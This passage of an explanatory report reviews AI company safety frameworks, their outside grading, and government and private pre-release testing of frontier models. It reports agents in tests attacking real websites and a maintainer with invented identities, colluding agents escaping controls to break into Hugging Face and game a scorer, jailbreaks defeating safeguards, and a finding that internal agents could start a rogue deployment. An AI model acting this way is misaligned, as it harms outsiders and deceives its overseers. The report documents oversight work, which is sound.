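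- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its model. The policy does not fix the tests in advance, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Readers therefore know roughly when the next report is due, but not what Anthropic will have measured.

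Under OpenAI's framework, when a model should be tested depends on the consequences of crossing each threshold. A test shortly before launch can be early enough for the High threshold but is far too late for the Critical one. The Future of Life Institute thinks OpenAI evaluates the risks of internal use too late, and recommends doing so before staff use a model widely.

Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). METR lists the company among the nine that say when they will test, and says such policies usually call for testing during training, before deployment and after it. Google DeepMind's framework has since expanded to cover internal deployment, but the institute still could not tell which body inside the company can stop a deployment without top executives' agreement.

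The main difference is that Anthropic commits to a publication schedule that outsiders can check, while OpenAI ties specific safeguards to specific stages of a model's life cycle. An outsider would need both kinds of commitment to know whether a particular model had been tested in time.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, did the most detailed scoring. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

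The authors also imagined a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion. It would score 51%. The figure separates two kinds of failure, which vary by area:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 28% |

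Companies could improve their governance a great deal by adopting each other's practices. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, for instance, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a chief risk officer. They have little to learn from each other about analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words like "severe" instead of measurable criteria. Most also scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming.

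The median score was low, at 18%, but the criteria come from industries with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural for a young field. They scored what each document promised, which may be more or less than the company does, so a company with excellent testers and a vague policy would score badly. The study's more useful finding is that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

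The Future of Life Institute graded companies' practices as well as their promises. It sent companies a survey and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks and the assessment of current flagship models. A panel of seven experts chose how to weigh the indicators and gave letter grades against absolute standards. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale up to 4.3.

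| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

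The five highest-ranked companies are also the five that answered the survey. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers also gave the panel more evidence in their favour. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also open to objection, because one rewards companies for completing the institute's own survey and the other rewards them for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models well.

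These two indicators don't affect the columns for risk assessment and safety frameworks. But the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The two gradings are therefore not independent, so Anthropic's first place in both is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are truthful.

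### Late and missing model reports

In spring 2025, two companies with established frameworks released models without the usual safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

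Google's explanation is harder to accept. The Seoul text requires a risk assessment before a company deploys a model and makes no exception for experimental releases. The public was using Gemini 2.5 Pro and could have misused it whatever Google called the release. However, the commitments set no deadline for public reporting, which weakens the case against Google. Google said it had tested the model before release, which would satisfy the duty to assess, but for those weeks outsiders had no report they could use to check this.

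OpenAI had a better argument on the wording. It already had models that reasoned better than GPT-4.1, so it is doubtful that GPT-4.1 matched "the most advanced models". Still, GPT-4.1 was a substantial upgrade for programmers, and a definition that covers only the most advanced models leaves out a model that many businesses may build into their products. OpenAI also judged for itself whether GPT-4.1 met the definition, without publishing the safety results others would have needed to dispute that judgment.

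The problems at xAI have lasted longer. It had only a draft framework by the Paris deadline and finished it months later. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a model card until August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations before the launch, but the company did not publish the results until later.

xAI's finished framework uses numerical benchmarks where most companies use descriptions, which is an unusual strength because numbers make a breach easier to recognise. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, no procedure links a breach to a decision about deployment, so the benchmarks have no practical effect. The institute also found no data from xAI on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the index and, for the first time, did not return the survey.

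### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made one of the clearest promises in the industry. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

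To make such a change, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the new text. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, and no outsider has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions so far, five of them from 2026.

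The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-resourced team create novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, which calls for a strong argument that even such a team would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

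Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

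Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer, so one company's pause might not reduce it. If careful companies stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic concedes this situation had "not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

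The institute's reviewers called such retreats a "moving goalpost" and said they had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute asks Anthropic to restore the pledge. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This is the best answer to Anthropic's argument, because if each company will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first, and a condition meant to deal with a race can help prolong it.

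Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company alone could fail. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors. Anthropic removed its pledge before facing that situation, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing its risk reports, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and getting explicit approval from the board and the Trust if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. A risk report must get a full outside review only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

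The new policy may no longer fit the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. They allow a company's "approaches" to evolve if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But signatories also commit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. That commitment is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic could go ahead because its rivals are no safer.

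The law is starting to limit this freedom. California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, and OpenAI has already faced such an allegation. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep some legal obligations separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI put its account of Californian and European requirements into a separate Frontier Governance Framework. There, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for requirements that differ from its policy. The promises that go furthest may therefore remain in the voluntary policies, which the companies can change most easily.

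## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Under a safety framework, a company tests its own models and interprets the results. Britain and the United States have each set up a government institute that tests the same models, often before release. Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, so access depends on agreements with developers.

### From Bletchley to five American agreements

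The arrangement dates from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, ten governments and the European Union met leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models, before and after deployment.

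The statement is weaker than a UK government press release suggested. The press release presented it as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies, but no company promises in the statement to give anyone access to an unreleased model. The statement also ties each government's role mainly to models developed in its own country, though it leaves governments free to protect their citizens from models deployed there. American companies build most frontier models, so Britain was offering to test models that the US government had a stronger claim to test.

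Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Press reports that year described companies as slow to provide access. The institute, by contrast, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promised details later. That summer, Anthropic said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 before launch.

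The United States put more in writing than Britain did. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after release. It would then suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

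Under the Trump administration, the American institute became CAISI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partners as Anthropic and OpenAI, which brings the total to five companies:

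- Anthropic and OpenAI, since August 2024, on renegotiated terms;
- Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, since May 2026.

The announcement does not mention Amazon or Meta. It describes CAISI's purpose as assessing capabilities that matter to national security. Testing can take place in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives feedback. CAISI's evaluations have included advanced models that were still unreleased.

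### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave both institutes a version of the model before its public release on 22 October. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the access only as "a limited period", so readers can't tell whether the testers had days or weeks.

The institutes ran separate tests in biology, cyber skills and software development, and tried to break the model's safeguards. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, using software tools and taking a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, then ran each command it proposed on an isolated machine and returned the output, until the model finished or ran out of time.

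Staff first tested the model on a separate set of practice tasks. They checked the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a missing program, and fixed them. They then ran the full tests, reviewed those results, and corrected a few more bugs they found in the tasks.

For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on older models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the scores.

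| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

In the American cyber test, the upgraded model did slightly worse than the best older model, solving 13 tasks to its 14, but in the British test it did better. The institutes estimated uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate of 32.5%, this gives about 7.5 percentage points, three times the American gap. The testers had also tuned their agent software to the two versions of Sonnet to avoid underestimating the new one, which makes small differences from OpenAI's models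 even harder to interpret.

In biology, the American testers used practical research questions from the LAB-Bench benchmark. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading data tables. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish the results.

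The American team tested the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and in most cases they worked. The British team added attacks of its own and found that it could "routinely" get round the version of the safeguards it tested. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems.

The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model. They published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model is "safe or appropriate for release". NIST's summary does not describe what, if anything, Anthropic changed in response. The company was free to fix the weaknesses, dispute them or do nothing.

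A developer also decides how much of a government test to include in its own model report. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing. The institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes that test. OpenAI's system card for o1 acknowledged the testing but left out the results.

### Claude Mythos Preview

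By 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed much harder tests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

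Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company involves a sequence of many steps. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

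The institute qualified this result because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview could therefore attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once given access to the network, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The limit on computing also mattered, because the model was still improving when it reached the maximum of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

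A month after the launch, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that the institute was by then building simulations with active defences.

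UK AISI's post on the April results describes the tests and their limits well, and outsiders can learn a good deal from it about the model's hacking ability. But it leaves out when the institute received the model and how long it had for testing, so readers can learn almost nothing about whether that was enough time.

### What the agreements leave out

No developer has to submit every model. The American memoranda of 2024 refer to "major new models" and, like the White House pledge on "major" releases, don't make clear whether upgrades count. In Britain, companies take part voluntarily.

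By September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

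Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received Mythos 5.1, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

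In October the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal left the developers free again to share models with Britain but did not require them to do so.

Neither institute can use these agreements to block a release. If testers found that a model gave reliable help with a biological weapon, they could tell the developer and warn ministers or other agencies, but the developer would still decide whether to launch. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST referred to "driving voluntary product improvements". The US government has powers outside CAISI's testing agreements to restrict models, and it used one in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to some of its models.

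The announced agreements also contain no rule on publication. CAISI has no public report for most of its evaluations, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the developer's own. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. That month, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House did not release the text. An unpublished standard may still help the companies that receive it, but outsiders can't use it to judge those companies.

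### Arguments for and against voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has the advantage of speed. The ISO/IEC standard for red-teaming has been in preparation since April 2025, while UK AISI published results on two versions of Mythos Preview within about a month of each other. A binding scheme would first have to define which models it covered, and the White House pledge showed that such a definition can become badly outdated. CAISI and the developers can adjust their arrangements as models change, and NIST says they wrote the agreements to allow for this.

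Trust may matter more, because a company takes a risk when it lends out a model with weakened safeguards, as developers often do for CAISI. UK AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Companies might be less forthcoming with a body that could punish them for what it finds. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for his institute's access to the models with the largest jumps in ability.

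Government testers can also draw on classified information. Someone who knows how a real weapons programme failed, or which flaws a foreign intelligence service exploits, can write a better test than someone working from published papers. Private testing firms can hire excellent specialists, but they normally can't use classified information when they test a developer's models.

However, the arrangement makes the tester dependent on the company it tests. A developer that dislikes a finding can send the next model late, or not at all. There is no good public evidence that a company has done this in response to a finding, but an institute that expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful. The September episode also showed that a request from a third party was enough to interrupt UK AISI's access, even though the institute had spent three years building good relations with the companies.

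CAISI's ties to the White House raise doubts about its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs both, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. A director hired in April lost the job within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

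Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also hiring their own evaluators. The best answer is that a government can know things a private evaluator can't and doesn't need the developer's fees. This is convincing only if the government tests the models that matter and someone outside the company learns the result. The case for trust and secrecy justifies withholding a recipe for a pathogen or the details of an unpatched flaw, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the date of a test, the version tested and whether the developer fixed what the testers found.

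### When UK AISI's own tests reached the outside world

Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

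In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

Testers had given the agents internet access to download tools, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. Testers had also turned off the developers' cyber filters, as was standard in the institute's cyber tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Testers had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to target real people, so nobody had told them.

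UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The earliest of the actions dated from 25 July, however, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The institute has since made three main changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and the simulated networks will have finer controls on what an agent can reach.
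- New monitoring will follow a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the intended solution works.

The institute is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR. It still can't say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The incident weakens part of the case for trusted testing, because the access that made these tests realistic also made them dangerous. To its credit, UK AISI published an account of its own mistakes, with numbers, which is more than most standards require of a developer.

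### How far the methods have become common

The institutes have shared software more successfully than they have agreed on tests. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its program for building and running evaluations, as open-source software that companies, universities and other governments can use. Teams using Inspect can still choose different tasks, time limits and pass marks. Even the British and American institutes, which work closely together, used different sets of cyber challenges in the Sonnet test, and the British set included 32 private ones. Private tasks are useful because they can't have been in a model's training data, but they also prevent other testers from repeating the work.

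An international network of government institutes has tried to align its members' testing methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public benchmarks, one of them covering fourteen languages, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their technical staff met weekly. NIST acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate current models, but the institutes wanted practice in running a test together more than new results. The network, now called NAAIMES, has since published its best-practice document on evaluations. That document excludes adversarial probing, so it offers no common method for the part of the Sonnet test in which both institutes defeated the safeguards.

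Guidance on containing agents during tests has developed faster since the summer of 2026. In October, CAISI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They include restricting agents to approved network addresses and red-teaming the controls before relying on them. UK AISI decided on similar measures after its own incident.

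There is still no standard way to test how safely an agent behaves while it carries out a task. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake, and testers would find out only if they read the record of every step.

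## Private evaluators, from contract testing to embedded teams

Private organisations test many of the same models as the government institutes, and a few now work inside developers' offices. The developer chooses which organisations to invite, and a contract sets what they may see and publish.

Most of these evaluators specialise. METR measures how far models can act on their own, for instance by automating AI research or sabotaging their developer's work. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and Irregular tests their hacking ability. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

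### What a testing contract allows

Developers tend to negotiate each contract separately, and the public rarely sees the terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI is a partial exception. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements and describes three kinds of work.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to an early version of a model. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions of the model with and without safeguards. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this may contain the only evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose.

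In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own tests. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know whether someone could retrain them to reach its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the big developers can run that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results instead of running it themselves. OpenAI changed its retraining process in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

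Expert probing is closer to consultation. OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that never refused, and to rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. METR has acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quoted, that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Refusing a fee removes one reason to please a developer, but an evaluator still depends on the developer for access to its next model.

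The publication terms are stricter than the payment terms. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish research from the work. Under the contract, the testers' own work product, the terms of the agreement, and anything a non-public model produces are confidential. A model version counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the tester wants to publish.

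Suppose a tester finds that an early version of a model gives good advice on growing a virus, and OpenAI then improves the safeguards and launches a later version. The tester can repeat the experiment on the public model, but the original result probably stays confidential because OpenAI never released the early version. The published excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI to answer a request to publish and no conditions under which it must approve one.

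OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR and Irregular have published assessments of GPT-5 after such a review, and Apollo Research has published one of o1, so OpenAI does approve some detailed reports. Outsiders can't tell how many it has refused or how much testers cut to get approval.

### How developers compared in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared external testing at eight developers in November 2025, using company documents and survey answers. It found no mention of such testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Arrangements at the other five varied widely.

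| Developer and model | External evaluators | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | Early versions of the model | By evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | No safety training or filters | By evaluators, with company approval for pre-release tests |
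| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | No safety training or filters | By evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given | No safety training or filters | By evaluators, without approval once the model is out |

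On this evidence, xAI gave outside evaluators the most time and about the deepest access, although it did badly in the institute's overall grades. But the figures come from xAI's own survey answers, and xAI didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can check the figures with them. OpenAI's terms look less generous, but readers can find out what METR did from its full report on GPT-5.

Google DeepMind lets outside evaluators choose their own methods, but its staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. OpenAI has the final say over which findings appear in its system card. Both developers therefore control the account of the testing that most readers will see.

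xAI and Z.ai reported that outside testers had finished before staff began using the model widely, but at OpenAI the testers finished afterwards, too late to warn the company about risks from its employees' use of the model.

The short time evaluators get with a model may be the weakest part of the arrangement. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release in September 2026 and reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR reported that it then received only four, while AEF-1 treats 20 as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to bring in outsiders when testing is most likely to produce a meaningful result, but this leaves the timing to the developer, who also has a launch date to meet.

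The public knows about the missing day because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1, which asks evaluators to report their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard gave SecureBio no power to demand more time, but because of the disclosure, readers have good reason to be cautious about the result.

### METR's assessment of agents inside four companies

Contract testing usually covers a single model shortly before launch. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead studied agents that developers were already using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models.

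METR asked what agents inside AI companies could do, whether they were likely to act against their developers' wishes, and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This conclusion doesn't imply that METR caught any agents doing so.

According to secureainow's commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which recommends the pilot as a model for legislation, the companies had no right to approve the final report. That is a large improvement on a contract that requires written approval. METR also assessed each company's use of AI as a whole and wants such assessments done often.

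METR calls its own report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. The four companies had all volunteered to take part.

### The Hugging Face attack and the outside inquiry

Two months later, in July 2026, some internal agents did act together without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

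OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

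Faults in the test contributed. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and it was usually the agents given those tasks that began looking for ways to cheat. The agents ran on separate machines but downloaded software from a shared store, which they used to communicate. A safer test would have required checking that every task could be solved and looking for hidden connections between agents.

The inquiry also offers evidence of what outsiders can do when a developer cooperates. At first OpenAI allowed the researchers two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

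That was too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Longer access would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because each transcript was extremely long.

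The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the researchers answered seven agreed questions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore explains a good deal about the agents' behavior but contains very little about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, Wijk and colleagues could describe the redactions and state on the first page whether they hid anything important. They reported no important omissions beyond those marked in the text. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30.

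They also acknowledged in writing, as evaluators rarely do, that concern about future access affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They still stand by their conclusions.

Others questioned the investigators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that it shares a building with staff from AI companies and that some of its people have close friends or partners at such companies.

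### Two tests that reached the public internet

Outside evaluators have also had failures. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that models had reached the public internet during its hacking exercises. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in its set-up had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, found credentials and used them to operate it, apparently treating it as part of the simulation.

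OpenAI (2026) described this as a basic configuration error, not a sophisticated escape by the model. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data but was still checking. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Irregular paused the tests and is writing a paper on how to contain such exercises.

Irregular's models already had the right instruction, but Irregular needed to confirm that the machines were offline before starting. UK AISI's accident in the same month needs a different remedy. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so clearer instructions might have helped.

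OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing. The review covers how to recognise a high-risk test, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate and monitor the models, when to stop a test, and whom to notify. OpenAI had been supplying models with reduced safeguards for years before announcing the review.

### The conditions that evaluators want

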